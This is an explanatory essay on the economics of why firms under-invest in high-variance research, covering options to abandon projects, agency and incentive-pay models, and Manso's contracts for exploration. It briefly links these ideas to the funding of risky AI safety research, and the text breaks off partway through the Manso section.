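# Why firms under-invest in high-variance research and development, and whether this explains the shortage of risky AI safety research

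## What high-variance research is and why a firm should be willing to fund it

High-variance research is research whose outcomes vary widely, usually with a high chance of failure and a small chance of a very large return. Examples include searching for a new class of drug and using the numbers inside a large AI model to try to work out what it is computing. Economists have long suspected that companies are reluctant to fund such projects. That would be odd, because most shareholders of a big company also own shares in many others, so they have little reason to care whether any single project fails.

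Bengt Holmström's *Agency Costs and Innovation* (1988), a conference paper published in a journal the following year, asked whether large firms might have rational grounds for innovating less than small ones. Kevin Bryan's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* (2016) asks more simply why a risk-neutral firm, meaning one that cares only about the expected return, would do too little "moonshot" research. Small firms seemed to produce more than their share of important innovations, but Holmström cautioned that this depends on what one counts as an innovation, and that small firms might simply innovate too much. He gave more weight to the fact that firms visibly ignore the textbook rule for handling risk.

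Firms' under-investment in high-variance research matters for AI safety because AI companies employ people who might attempt the riskiest safety research. If firms reject high-variance projects for reasons unrelated to AI, those reasons may also apply to safety research at AI companies.

### The case for going by the expected return

Suppose a project costs $1 million and has a 10% chance of paying $20 million and a 90% chance of paying nothing. Its mean, or expected payoff, is the sum of each possible payoff times its probability: 0.1 × $20 million + 0.9 × $0 = $2 million. After the cost, the expected profit is $1 million. A safe project that costs the same and always returns $1.5 million earns half that profit, $0.5 million.

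The variance measures spread as the average squared distance from the mean, which here is 0.1 × 18² + 0.9 × 2² = 36. Its square root, the standard deviation, is 6. Luigi Buzzacchi (2022), in *Combining portfolios of risky research projects within a science of science funding*, defines a research project's return as the mean of its possible results and its risk as their standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation don't capture skew, the lopsidedness of the spread. A project that pays 4 nine times in ten and loses 16 the tenth time also has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 6, yet it nearly always succeeds. High-variance research usually has positive skew, with many small losses and a rare large win.

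The example project has a 90% chance of failing. If somebody holds many such projects and their results are independent, the chance that all of them fail is much lower.

| Projects | Total cost | Successes needed to avoid a loss | Chance of an overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 35% |
| 30 | 30 | 2 | 18% |
| 100 | 100 | 5 | 2% |

The expected profit per project is 1 in every row. Only the risk shrinks, because it is idiosyncratic, meaning specific to one project or firm, and an investor can remove it by holding many. Holding many does not remove the risk of a recession, which hits nearly everything an investor owns at once.

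A shareholder who owns a small stake in each of a hundred firms, each with one long shot, also gets the result in the bottom row of the table, so no single firm has to run a hundred projects. She should want each firm to pick the project with the highest expected return, regardless of the spread. Kenneth Arrow reached the same conclusion in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), arguing that a risky activity is worth undertaking if its expected return beats the market rate, "no matter what the variance". The textbook version is the net present value rule, under which a firm discounts a project's expected future returns at a rate that reflects only the risk investors cannot diversify away, and accepts the project if the total exceeds the cost.

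Arrow added in a footnote that his statement rests on some unstated assumptions. One is that the projects are independent. Suppose instead that all hundred depend on a single scientific hypothesis that has an even chance of being right. Each project succeeds with probability 0.2 if the hypothesis is right, and they all fail if it is wrong. Each project still has a 10% chance of success overall, and the correlation between any two is only about 0.11, but the chance that the whole set loses money rises from 2% to 50%. Such a loss would be a disaster for the manager of the research programme, but it may matter little to a shareholder who also owns banks and supermarkets, unless the hypothesis fails just when her other investments are doing badly.

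The problem is different when the budget allows only one bet. A founder with all her savings in one project has a 90% chance of losing them. A company can be in a similar position if failure would bring down the rest of the business. If failure would also destroy operations worth 2, the expected loss from that is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. This exceeds the expected profit of 1, so even a risk-neutral owner should turn the project down.

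A firm may also struggle to estimate the chance of success, which the example puts at 0.1. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Richard Nelson (2006) reviewed his own 1959 paper and Arrow's, and concluded that neither he nor Arrow had fully seen the problem with describing research by tidy probability distributions. Often nobody had even imagined the path a technology later took, let alone assigned it a probability. In the example, the break-even probability is 0.05. If the true chance of success is 0.04, a hundred projects lose money about 63% of the time, and pooling more of them makes a loss more likely. A firm would be slow to discover this from experience, since twenty failures in a row happen 12% of the time when the chance of success is 0.1 and 44% of the time when it is 0.04.

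This is a weakness in the benchmark, but it does not obviously favour caution. An owner who thinks 0.1 and 0.04 equally likely should act on the average, 0.07, which gives an expected payoff of 1.4 for a cost of 1.

### Why the right to stop makes variance worth more

So far variance has been harmless at best. Once a firm can abandon a project halfway, it becomes an advantage.

The cost in the example might be split into 0.2 for a first experiment and 0.8 for finishing the work. If the experiment reveals whether the project will succeed (a generous assumption), the firm always pays the 0.2 but pays the 0.8 only in the one case in ten where the project will succeed. Expected profit then rises from 1 to 0.1 × (20 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 1.72.

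A wider spread of payoffs creates value even when the average stays the same. A project that costs 1 in total and will certainly pay 0.9 is not worth funding. If it instead pays either 0 or 1.8 with equal chances, the average is still 0.9, but the firm can spend 0.2 on the experiment and the remaining 0.8 only if the result is good. Its expected profit is then 0.5 × (1.8 − 0.8) − 0.2 = 0.3. If the project pays 9 with probability 0.1 and nothing otherwise, the average is again 0.9, but the expected profit rises to 0.62. Profit rises with the spread because the firm can stop early in the bad cases and still collect the full payoff in the good ones. A noisier experiment would reduce these profits, and one that revealed nothing would eliminate the advantage.

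Kevin Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked this out for a project with many stages. The firm pays as it goes, collects nothing until the end, learns more about the eventual benefit at each stage, and can quit at any point. They assume that the benefit is normally distributed, with a standard deviation that shrinks in proportion to the expected remaining cost. The best policy is then to continue as long as the expected benefit stays above a cutoff. With no uncertainty, the cutoff equals the remaining cost, and it falls as uncertainty grows. Once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.25 times the remaining cost, the cutoff drops below zero, so the firm should sometimes continue even if completing the project would on average do harm, because it can still quit later.

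In their example, an oil company can order a seismic test before drilling. The test does nothing to the oil in the ground, but it is cheap and the company learns a lot from it. Ordering it can make sense even on a field where drilling straight away would lose money on average.

*The pure advantage of risk in production* (Mandler, 2017) shows that the advantage of risk does not depend on a long sequence of stages. A producer tries an uncertain method, learns how good it is, and returns to the old reliable method if it disappoints. Mandler compares two uncertain methods that have the same average result, but one has more widely spread results (a mean-preserving spread). The riskier method never leads to lower expected output and generally leads to higher, because the producer can fall back on the old method when the results are bad.

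All of this assumes that somebody stops the failing project. Holmström points out that the project's leader may want to continue when the firm would not, and probably knows more than the firm about the project's chances of success.

### What firms do instead

According to Holmström, firms invest very differently from how the textbook says they should. They care about idiosyncratic risk. They set aside a fixed sum for investment each year and receive far more proposals than it will cover. They choose among the proposals through central review and require returns well above what the capital markets charge. He doubted that ignorance explained this, because financial markets quickly adopted the mathematics of option pricing, which is far harder than net present value.

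Later evidence supports his claim about required returns. David Matsa, Iwan Meier, Vefa Tarhan and a colleague matched 127 survey replies from finance chiefs of US companies to public accounts. According to Kellogg Insight's *Why Do Companies Turn Down Profitable Investments?*, those firms paid about 8% a year for their capital on average and demanded 15% from a new project. If the example project paid off after five years, its expected payoff of 2 would be worth 1.36 today at 8%, which is more than the cost, so the firm should go ahead. At 15% it would be worth 0.99, just short of the cost.

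However, a high hurdle rate counts just as heavily against safe projects with distant payoffs, so the survey is evidence of caution in general but tells us little about variance. *Risk Management and Capital Budgeting* (Décaire 2018) provides more direct evidence. It uses data on individual projects to infer the discount rate each firm implicitly applied, and finds that firms on average raise the rate when a project's idiosyncratic risk is high, which diversified owners would not want. It also finds that a firm's hierarchy affects how its managers price such risk, which suggests looking for causes inside the firm.

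### Four things that are easily mistaken for high variance

Research spending is the most common substitute for the variance of a firm's projects, since companies report their spending but not the variance, but it is a poor one. *Is R&D risky?* (Bromiley, Rau and Zhang, 2017) compared research spending, and research spending as a share of sales, with 11 measures of a firm's risk, including swings in its share price and profits. It found no consistent positive link in samples of 1,907 to 3,908 firms over 13 years. The two spending measures did not rise and fall together either. Other scholars have used the same measures to represent a firm's time horizon or its need to process information, so it is hard to know what a result based on them means.

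Steady company results don't show that the underlying research projects are safe. A firm that runs a hundred long shots at once will post fairly steady results, for the reason shown in the table, and so will a firm that makes small improvements to existing products, so company-level data can't distinguish the two. Output figures for particular technologies can also mislead. Mandler observes that producers cut back a risky method when it disappoints, so its recorded output tends to look worse than a safe method's even where trying it was the right decision. So a rising research budget is not evidence that a company is taking risks, and neither a flat budget nor a string of disappointments proves that it isn't.

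Writers also use long horizons as a stand-in for high variance. In *Few companies take too many moonshots. Most R&D portfolios take too few*, an article for the investor group FCLTGlobal, Allen He compares research projects to share options, which gain value from both volatility and time to maturity, and uses "long-horizon" and "high-risk" interchangeably. The comparison holds for volatility but is weaker for time, because the owner of a share option pays nothing to wait, while a research team draws salaries every month and a rival may get there first. A long horizon also doesn't imply high risk, since a twenty-year follow-up of patients may be nearly certain to yield a useful answer, while a two-week experiment can be very risky. The option analogy explains why long shots can be valuable but doesn't establish the article's headline claim that companies hold too few of them, though that claim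 may well be right.

Novelty is a better indicator of high variance, at least in citations. In the studies that Buzzacchi reviews, Azoulay and colleagues found in 2011 that investigators who used more novel keywords had more hits and also more flops, and Wang and colleagues found in 2017 that novel papers were more likely to rank among the most cited and that their citation counts varied more. But the link holds only on average, since a new technique can bring a modest and dependable improvement, and an attempt to solve a famous old problem with well-known tools will probably yield nothing.

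High variance is different from danger to others. A dangerous experiment can be almost sure to work, and a mathematician who spends five years on a failed proof has done very risky research without hurting anyone. Harm to outsiders is an externality, meaning a harm or benefit to people other than those who decide, and an owner does not reduce it by pooling a hundred projects. People who call an AI project "risky" may mean either that it may fail or that it may injure people. The difference matters because the pooling argument supports funding the first kind of work and has no bearing on the second.

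### Why spillovers do not solve the puzzle

An older and better-known reason to expect too little private research is that knowledge is expensive to produce and cheap to copy. This would be a problem even if every project had a guaranteed result. Nelson made the argument for basic science in 1959, and Arrow extended it to invention in general in 1962. In Arrow's example, someone discovers that a metal resists high heat. The inventor might collect from everyone who uses the metal for that purpose, but the discovery also prompts others to test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could let the inventor charge them for the hint. Selling the information directly is also difficult, because buyers can't judge its value until they have it, and by then they have it without paying.

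The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *Reasons for Public Support of Research and Development* (1998) says that these spillovers raise society's return on research without raising the firm's. Arrow expected the shortfall in investment to be worst in basic research, whose results are used mainly in further research.

If a project costs 1 and is certain to produce benefits of 3, of which the firm can capture 0.8, the firm will turn it down because its owners would lose 0.2. This is under-investment relative to society's return, but not relative to the owners' return. Variance plays no part in the decision, because the benefits are certain.

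The two problems can look alike from outside. Arrow also showed that an inventor may collect the whole immediate gain from a modest improvement but only part of the gain from a radical one. If a new process cuts the cost of a good from 10 to 9, the inventor can charge the industry a royalty of 1, the price stays at 10, and he keeps the whole gain. If it cuts the cost from 10 to 2, the most profitable price may be 8, and buyers get some of the benefit. Similarly, if a firm could keep only 9 of the 20 that the long shot pays one time in ten, its expected payoff would be 0.9, and it would decline. To an observer, the firm would appear to be avoiding risk, although it was only maximising its expected return.

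So a shortage of moonshots does not by itself show that firms dislike variance. The puzzle arises only when a firm passes up a project because its result is uncertain, even though the project has the higher expected return to the firm's owners after spillovers. Arrow listed the riskiness of research and the difficulty of capturing its benefits as separate reasons for under-investment, and he gave a different explanation for each.

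### Owners do not do the research

That explanation started with fire insurance. An insurer will not cover a building for more than it is worth, because the owner might then prefer it to burn, and even ordinary cover makes people a little careless. The insurer cannot easily tell bad luck from a bad decision. People who are protected against bad outcomes have less reason to work to avoid them, a problem Arrow called the "moral factor" and economists now call moral hazard. A policy that paid out whenever a research project failed would greatly reduce the effort people put into the project. A large corporation with many small projects can act as its own insurer, but Arrow thought this an imperfect solution, because managers who no longer receive the full reward of their decisions have less reason to make good ones.

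Economists now describe the problem as one between a principal, who pays for work, and an agent, who does the work and knows more about it. Shareholders are principals to the executives, and executives are principals to the researchers. The agency cost is the value lost because the agent wants something different and the principal cannot fully observe what the agent does. Bryan gives the example of a surgeon. A hospital cannot watch every movement of the knife, and a patient may do badly through bad luck, so neither effort nor results are a reliable basis for pay.

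Incentive problems arise only when there is some hidden conflict of interest. Holmström notes that an adviser who only evaluates projects, for a flat fee, has no reason to lie about them. Problems begin when the work demands effort that nobody can see, when the agent owns the idea and knows its value better than the buyer does, or when the agent's future job prospects depend on which project he takes on and how it turns out. Research tends to involve all of these. Holmström adds that innovation projects are likely to fail, hard to foresee, slow, heavily dependent on human effort, and so unlike one another that a manager has little to compare them with. The researcher cannot diversify away the risk of such a project, but the owners can, so Holmström treats the principal as risk-neutral.

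Bryan finds four explanations in the paper. Pay that depends on results exposes employees to risk, so a firm may prefer a safer project with a lower expected return. A firm with a good reputation among investors has more to lose from a failure. Researchers with many possible projects are hard to motivate on any one of them, which gives small firms with fewer options an advantage. And high-variance tasks are best grouped together, which is a reason to leave them to small firms while large ones do the incremental work. Holmström also argued that innovation needs exceptional tolerance for failure, and later economists have asked how to pay for exploration without paying for idleness. Others have studied whether competition pushes companies towards safe or risky projects.

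## Sharing risk with the people who do the research

A complete insurance market would remove the problem. Arrow imagined an economy in which people could trade contracts that pay out only in a particular state of the world, such as a year of good rainfall. Firms would sell off their risks in advance and choose projects for their expected profit. Moral hazard rules this out for research. Anyone can measure rainfall, but an invention's success or failure comes from what Arrow called an "inextricable tangle" of uncertainty and the choices of the people in charge.

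Arrow described two compromises. Under coinsurance, which medical insurers use, the insurer covers only part of a loss, so the customer still has a reason to avoid it. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer pays whatever the work costs plus a fee, as armed forces do for equipment whose cost is very uncertain. The government then bears the risk, which it can easily afford, and can hire the most productive firm instead of the one most willing to take risks. But the firm then has little reason to keep its costs down.

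A researcher on a fixed salary has something like a cost-plus contract, since she gets the same pay whether or not the project works. Paying her partly by results is a form of coinsurance, and the firm has to decide how much of the project's risk she should bear.

### The best share

Holmström worked this out with a model that he and Paul Milgrom had published in 1987. A firm hires a researcher for a single project, whose result is

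x = e + noise.

Her effort is e, and the noise follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². So μ is the project's average return if she makes only the effort she would make anyway. Working harder raises the average but does not change the variance. The firm sees x but not e, and pays her αx + β, where α is the incentive strength (the share of the result that she receives) and β is a fixed salary. Effort costs her ke²/2, so each extra unit costs her more than the last.

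The firm is risk-neutral, and r measures how much the researcher dislikes risk. Holmström assumes a form of risk aversion (exponential utility) under which her uncertain pay is worth ½rα²σ² less to her than a guaranteed sum equal to its average.

1. One more unit of effort brings her α and costs her ke. She stops where the two are equal, so e = α/k.
2. Together, the firm and the researcher get the expected result minus her costs, μ + e − ke²/2 − ½rα²σ². The salary β drops out because it only moves money between them.
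3. Substituting e = α/k gives μ + α/k − α²/(2k) − ½rα²σ², which is highest when **α = 1/(1 + rkσ²)**. The joint surplus is then **μ + 1/(2k(1 + rkσ²))**.

The researcher will turn down the job unless her salary makes up for her costs, so the firm ends up paying for her exposure to risk even though its owners don't mind risk themselves. If the firm could see her effort, it would offer a fixed salary on condition that she worked at e = 1/k. She would bear no risk, and the surplus would be μ + 1/(2k).

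Holmström and Milgrom proved that the best scheme is for pay to rise in a straight line with results when the agent can continuously adjust her effort as she sees how she is doing. James Mirrlees had shown that, with normally distributed noise, a firm could in theory do much better with a flat wage and a severe penalty for results so bad that a hard worker would almost never produce them. Holmström's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), calls this example extremely unrealistic and explains that such schemes go wrong because people can usually see how they are doing and adjust. For example, a salesperson who is far short of her monthly target on the 28th will hold back sales to get a head start on the next month's bonus. Straight-line pay avoids this by giving her the same reward for the next sale whatever has happened so far.

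### A better project that the firm turns down

Suppose k = 1 and r = 2, and the firm can choose only one of two projects. The risky one has a higher mean return and a much higher variance.

| | Safe project | Risky project |
|---|---|---|
| Mean return apart from effort (μ) | 1.000 | 1.200 |
| Variance (σ²) | 0.250 | 4.500 |
| Best share for the researcher (α) | 0.667 | 0.100 |
| Her effort (e) | 0.667 | 0.100 |
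| Cost of that effort | 0.222 | 0.005 |
| Cost of her exposure to risk | 0.111 | 0.045 |
| Joint surplus | 1.333 | 1.250 |
| Joint surplus if the firm could see effort | 1.500 | 1.700 |

The firm picks the safe project, although the risky one would be worth more if effort were visible. Net present value would not predict this choice, but the choice fits Décaire's finding that firms apply a higher discount rate to projects with more idiosyncratic risk.

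The researcher bears less risk on the risky project because the firm cuts her share so far. Hidden effort reduces the risky project's surplus by 0.45, of which 0.405 is the value of the work she no longer does and only 0.045 is compensation for risk. Keeping her share at 0.667 would restore the effort, but the compensation for risk would rise to 2, making the project's surplus negative.

### How much the firm can lose

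The firm can lose at most 1/(2k), or 0.5 in the example, from being unable to observe researchers' effort. This is the value of the effort that incentives induce. However noisy the results are, the firm can always pay a flat wage, forgo that effort and collect μ.

There is a limit to how good a risky project the firm will turn down. With a variance of 4.5, the firm chooses the risky project over the safe one once its μ exceeds 1.283. With unlimited variance, the threshold would be 1.333, so the firm would choose a project with a μ of 3 at any variance. The model can explain why a firm passes up a risky project that is moderately better than the safe one, but not why it would turn down one that is several times better.

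The limit is less reassuring if effort matters more in some projects than in others. The model assumes that an hour of work adds the same amount to any project, but in research, effort may make a very large payoff possible. If each unit of effort adds v to the result instead of 1, the most the firm can lose becomes v²/(2k). With k = 1, raising v from 1 to 3 raises that maximum from 0.5 to 4.5. A firm might then reject a far better project because nearly all of its value depends on effort that nobody can see or reward.

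The loss is smaller for long shots, because the formula treats the noise as symmetrical and so overstates how much risk lowers the value of a long shot. Take the project from the previous section that pays 20 one time in ten, and give the researcher a tenth of the payoff. She has a one-in-ten chance of receiving 2, which is worth 0.2 on average. The formula subtracts 0.36 for risk and gives a value of −0.16, which cannot be right, because she cannot lose anything. The exact value for someone with her risk aversion is about 0.05, which is still a heavy discount from 0.2 but a smaller one than the formula gives.

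Another difficulty, which Holmström himself points out, is that most employees are on fixed pay. If a firm pays a flat wage on both the safe project and the risky one, the surplus from each is its μ, and the firm should choose the project with the higher μ. The risk-sharing explanation therefore works only where something the researcher values, such as a bonus or a promotion, depends on results.

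### Watching the work instead of the results

A firm that can't rely on results can look for other evidence of effort. In Holmström's extension of the model, the firm also receives a supervisor's report, which measures effort with some error. The noisier the project, the more weight the firm should put on the report and the more it should spend on making it accurate. By this logic, managers who tell their staff that it is fine to fail should also watch them more closely.

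In the example, tying pay partly to the supervisor's report can reverse the firm's choice. Suppose the supervisor's error is independent of the project's noise and has a variance of 0.5. The best contract for the risky project then gives the researcher 0.05 of the result and 0.47 of the supervisor's report. The risky project's surplus rises to 1.46, compared with 1.38 for the safe project with the same supervisor. But if the error variance is above about 1.6, the safe project again has the larger surplus.

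A research supervisor may well be that unreliable. She can see that someone is at a desk, but it is much harder to tell whether a month on a failed approach was well spent. Holmström adds that a firm may be unable to act on accurate reports, because supervisors can collude with the people they supervise.

Comparing two teams can also help if they face the same obstacles, because one team's result shows how much of the other's was due to luck. A firm might therefore sensibly pay for overlapping projects, even if they look wasteful. Holmström expected such comparisons to help little in innovation, because each project's risks are largely specific to that project.

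The firm can instead take away the alternatives to working. Holmström compares a job done at home, where the employee can watch television, with the same job done in an office, where there is nothing better to do than work. In his example, a flat salary is enough to get the effort the firm wants in the office. At home, the firm has to offer a share of the result and compensate the employee for the risk that comes with it. The worse a firm is at measuring results, the more it gains from restricting what people do with their time. For research, these restrictions may do more harm than good. Holmström thought that rigid rules discourage experiments and drive away inventive people, and some of the forbidden activities might have produced useful results.

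### Evidence from pay in risky jobs

The formula for α implies that pay should depend less on results where results are noisier. Prendergast (2002) reviewed tests of this prediction in *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* and found little support for it.

| Occupation | Less output pay where risk is higher | No significant link | More output pay where risk is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
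| Executives | 3 studies | 5 | 3 |
| Sharecroppers | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Franchising | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Sharecroppers, who farm someone else's land for a share of the crop, kept a larger share where profits or yields varied more. Companies in riskier lines of business were more likely to franchise their outlets, which leaves most of the profit with the person running the shop. Two franchising studies found no significant link between risk and franchising. One of them, by Anderson and Schmittlein, looked at electronics firms. Holmström had cited it in support of his own theory because it found more in-house salespeople in uncertain markets.

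Prendergast's explanation is that uncertainty changes who makes the decisions. He describes a construction company with projects in Canada and Armenia. The company knows how to do business in Canada, so headquarters makes most of the decisions there and pays the local manager a salary with a small bonus. In Armenia, headquarters doesn't know what the manager should do, so it leaves the decisions to him. It ties his pay to the project's profit to keep him from misusing that freedom.

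In the simplest version of his model, an employee can work on either of two tasks, whose returns are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The firm does not know which task is better, so if it assigns one, it gets the average return. The employee knows both returns, so letting him choose gains the firm about 0.56σ on average, or about 0.85σ with three tasks. The firm gets this gain only if his pay depends on output, since otherwise he picks the task he enjoys. The gain grows with σ, just as the right to stop a failing project is worth more when returns vary more. Measuring output costs more than watching effort, so the firm switches to output pay once σ is large enough.

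This is a serious objection to the pay formula, but it is less clear that it solves the problem for high-variance research, because the result depends on a good measure of output. A landlord can weigh a harvest, but the manager in Armenia may be able to doctor the accounts to keep a bad project alive. Prendergast shows that if such distortion gets worse as uncertainty rises, riskier settings can instead have weaker output pay. Much research looks more like the manager's case, since years may pass before anyone knows what a result is worth.

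Prendergast does not deny that employees dislike bearing risk, and people who can tolerate risk may end up in risky jobs. He cites a study of sharecropping by Ackerberg and Botticini which found that, after allowing for which farmers end up with which contracts, richer farmers were more likely to pay a fixed rent and so bear all the risk themselves, as the risk-sharing model predicts. Evidence on executives does not support the model, though. *Yesterday's Heroes* (Cheng, Hong and Scheinkman, 2010) found no relationship between the share of a firm that its insiders own and several measures of the firm's risk, including share-price volatility.

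A laboratory experiment avoids the problem of who ends up in which job. In *Revisiting the Trade-off Between Risk and Incentives*, Corgnet and Hernán-González had some participants set the pay of others who worked for them. When the link between effort and output was noisier, the employers cut performance pay and raised fixed pay, as the model predicts. Yet their workers produced substantially more than those in the less noisy setting. If research staff behave the same way, the model overstates the cost of risky projects, because lost effort accounts for nine-tenths of that cost in the worked example.

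### Paying managers to like variance

A stock option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. The holder gains if the share price rises above that level and can leave the option unused if it falls below. Bigger swings in the share price therefore make the option more valuable. If firms are cautious because their managers dislike risk, giving those managers options looks like an easy way to encourage risk-taking.

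In *Managerial incentives and risk-taking*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2006) studied how firms' policies vary with "vega", the sensitivity of a chief executive's wealth to the volatility of the firm's shares. After controlling for the sensitivity of that wealth to the share price, they found that firms whose chief executives had a higher vega spent relatively more on research and development and less on plant and equipment, were less diversified, and borrowed more. Causation also ran the other way, since firms with riskier policies tended to give their executives a higher vega.

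That feedback makes correlations hard to interpret, and so does firms' choice of executives. In *Managerial Attributes, Incentives, and Performance*, Coles and a co-author split the variation in executives' incentives into parts due to the firm and to the individual. Fixed differences between managers accounted for 60% of the explained variation in vega, which the researchers interpret as differences in risk aversion. Firms that grant many options and pursue risky policies may simply have hired less risk-averse executives.

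Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, avoided this problem. Many firms set option grants through plans that cover several years, and the rules of those plans produce large increases at times that have little to do with the firm's prospects. They compared these increases with later changes in risk and estimated that granting a CEO 10% more options raises the volatility of the firm's shares by 2.8% to 4.2%. If a firm's shares had an annual volatility of 40%, it would rise to about 41% or 42%.

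Stock options make executives take more risk, but Shue and Townsend attribute the increase largely to higher debt, which makes shares more volatile without changing the firm's research projects. Coles and colleagues found that research spending also rises, but this is weak evidence that options encourage riskier research, because a firm can spend more without funding higher-variance projects.

Options may even encourage the wrong kind of risk. *Executive Stock Options, Differential Risk-Taking Incentives, and Firm Value* argues that options push managers towards risks that affect the whole market, because a manager can hedge those with her own investments. She cannot easily hedge a bet on one drug or one scientific idea. Options also give researchers little incentive to take risks, since a single project rarely moves the share price of a large company.

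### Scientists who choose their own risk

In Holmström's model, the researcher chooses how hard to work but not how risky her project is. In *Rationalizing risk aversion in science*, Gross and Bergstrom (2024) let scientists choose both and assume that the people who reward them can see neither. A scientist who publishes nothing may have tried something difficult or done very little. Rewarding publication encourages effort, but it also penalises anyone whose ambitious project fails. Contracts that reward early failure are one attempt to encourage effort without that penalty.

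In Gross and Bergstrom's numerical example, a scientist chooses an effort e and a risk q, each between 0 and 1. She gets a publishable result with probability e(1 − q), and that result is worth q on average. Riskier projects fail more often but are worth more when they succeed. Average output is e × q × (1 − q), which peaks at 0.25, with full effort and a risk of ½. Gross and Bergstrom then let the scientific community choose the rewards that leave its members best off, given that effort is costly and scientists dislike risking their livelihoods. Under these rewards, scientists work less hard and choose safer projects, and average output falls to about 0.203, 19% below the maximum.

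A planner who cared only about progress could get the full 0.25 by rewarding major discoveries much more. Scientists would be worse off, because more of them would end up with little to show for their work. So there is a shortfall if we judge by scientific output, but the scientists themselves would choose it. Shareholders have less reason to accept it, because they do not depend on any one project for a living.

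Gross and Bergstrom's proof that scientists take too little risk covers only the case where effort changes the chance of publication and nothing else. A second numerical example, in which effort also improves the published results, gives the same pattern. They expect the pattern to hold more generally but could not prove it. They also assume that all scientists are alike and that each attempts a single study.

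The distortion disappears if effort is visible, even when nobody can see how much risk a scientist took. The community can then pay everyone who worked hard the same amount, so nobody has a reason to avoid a project that might fail. Gross and Bergstrom exclude particle physics and space exploration from their model because people in huge teams can see who is working. An industrial laboratory, where managers and colleagues see each other every day, may have less of a problem than a university. Its researchers could still choose safe projects if they expect their next employer to judge them on a list of publications.

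## Paying for exploration when failure looks like idleness

A firm that punishes researchers who produce nothing discourages ambitious attempts along with idleness. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) examines how a firm can reward honest attempts without also rewarding idleness. The linear pay model relied on the researcher's dislike of risk, but in Manso's model both the researcher and the firm's owners are indifferent to risk. His model relies instead on learning, because a researcher who tries a new method learns something she can use later, even if the attempt fails.

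### Two periods and a choice of method

In each of two periods, the researcher can shirk, use a known method (which economists call "exploitation") or try an untested one ("exploration"). The firm sees whether she succeeds but not which option she chose.

Suppose the known method succeeds with probability 0.55. The new method has a 0.45 chance of being good, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.9, and otherwise it succeeds with probability 0.1. Its chance of success on the first attempt is therefore 0.45 × 0.9 + 0.55 × 0.1 = 0.46, which is lower than the known method's. A success raises its chance of success on the next attempt to about 0.80, and a failure lowers it to about 0.17. So a researcher who tries the new method should keep it if it works and go back to the known one if it doesn't.

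- Known method in both periods: 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 expected successes.
- New method first: 0.46 + 0.46 × 0.804 + 0.54 × 0.55 = 1.127 expected successes.

Trying the new method lowers a researcher's expected successes by 0.09 in the first period and raises them by 0.117 in the second. The net gain is small because she has only one period to use what she learns. Over ten periods, if she chose a method after the first attempt and kept to it, she would expect 6.46 successes, compared with 5.5 if she never tried the new method.

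She also needs to learn the result of the first attempt before she makes the second. If she learned it only at the end, trying the new method would mean using it twice, for 0.92 expected successes, and she would do better with the known one. Manso concludes that a firm that wants exploration must give prompt feedback.

### What a bonus and a threat do to her choice

If the firm pays the same bonus for every success, the two methods are equally tiring and her job is safe, the researcher wants what the firm wants. She tries the new method because doing so gives her 1.127 expected successes over the two periods, while staying with the old method gives her 1.10. But she would expect to use the new method 1.46 times, so she will refuse it if each use takes extra effort worth more than about 2% of the bonus. If the firm pays only for success in the second period, she compares 0.667 expected successes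 with 0.55, and will accept extra effort worth up to 8% of the bonus per use.

Dismissal can also deter her from exploring. Suppose the firm dismisses anyone who fails in the first period, and she earns nothing afterwards. Trying the new method now gives her 0.46 + 0.37 = 0.83 expected successes, while the known method gives her 0.55 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.8525, so she stays with the known method. The firm would still prefer her to explore, because it can hire a replacement after a failure and expect the same 1.127 successes in total, but the replacement would collect any bonuses earned after that failure.

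This reversal depends on the short horizon. If there were a third period and she were dismissed only for failing in the first, she would expect 1.20 successes from the new method and 1.155 from the known one, so she would take the risk. However, the new method fails at first only slightly more often than the known one, 54% of the time against 45%. Her risk of losing her job would rise to 90% if the new method were a long shot that failed nine times in ten.

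### The cheapest contract that works

The best contract also depends on how often shirking succeeds. Suppose a success is worth 100 to the firm, either method takes the researcher effort worth 3 per period, and shirking takes no effort but still succeeds a quarter of the time. The firm cannot pay her less than zero. Manso's formulas then give the cheapest contract for each kind of work.

| Result in each period | Total pay to get the known method | Total pay to get exploration |
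|---|---|---|
| Failure, then failure | 0 | 0 |
| Failure, then success | 10 | 10 |
| Success, then failure | 13 | 0 |
| Success, then success | 23 | 17.9 |

Under the exploration contract, a researcher who fails and then succeeds earns 10, while one who succeeds and then fails earns nothing. The firm does not reward an early success on its own, because the known method is more likely to produce one. Two successes in a row are better evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Someone who tries it gets them 37% of the time, compared with 30% for someone who uses the known method throughout and 14% for someone who shirks first and then uses the known method.

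The firm tolerates early failure here but doesn't pay for it. Whether it should pay depends on whether early failure or double success is stronger evidence that the researcher tried the new method. Compared with someone using the known method, a researcher who tries the new one is 1.20 times as likely to fail at first and 1.22 times as likely to succeed twice. Double success is slightly better evidence, so the firm rewards that. If the chance that the new method is good were 0.44 instead of 0.45, early failure would be the better evidence. The firm should then pay for early failure if the researcher would otherwise be tempted by the known method. It would also have to raise the bonus for later success, or she could collect the payment for failing by doing nothing. Early failure is usually the better evidence when the new method is unlikely to work, because such methods nearly always fail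 at first.

Holmström also recommended tolerance for failure, but his reason was that noisy results are a poor basis for pay. In Manso's model, the researcher's pay still depends heavily on results, but on later ones.

A firm that can keep its promises loses little in this example. Suppose the new method takes more effort than the known one. Exploration is worth its full cost if the effort is below about 4.85 per period, and the firm will fund it up to about 4.7. If firms pass up projects much better than those between these two limits, the more likely reason is that they cannot make their promises believable.

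### Why the promise has to hold

If the firm can set pay for only one period at a time, it can't get the researcher to explore, however much it pays. After an early success, the new method will probably work again, so a second-period bonus of 5.4 is enough to keep her working, and the firm will offer no more than that. First-period pay then has to persuade her to explore. To keep her from shirking, an early success must pay at least 15.4 more than an early failure. But if it pays more than about 1.1 extra, she will prefer the known method, so no first-period bonus meets both conditions.

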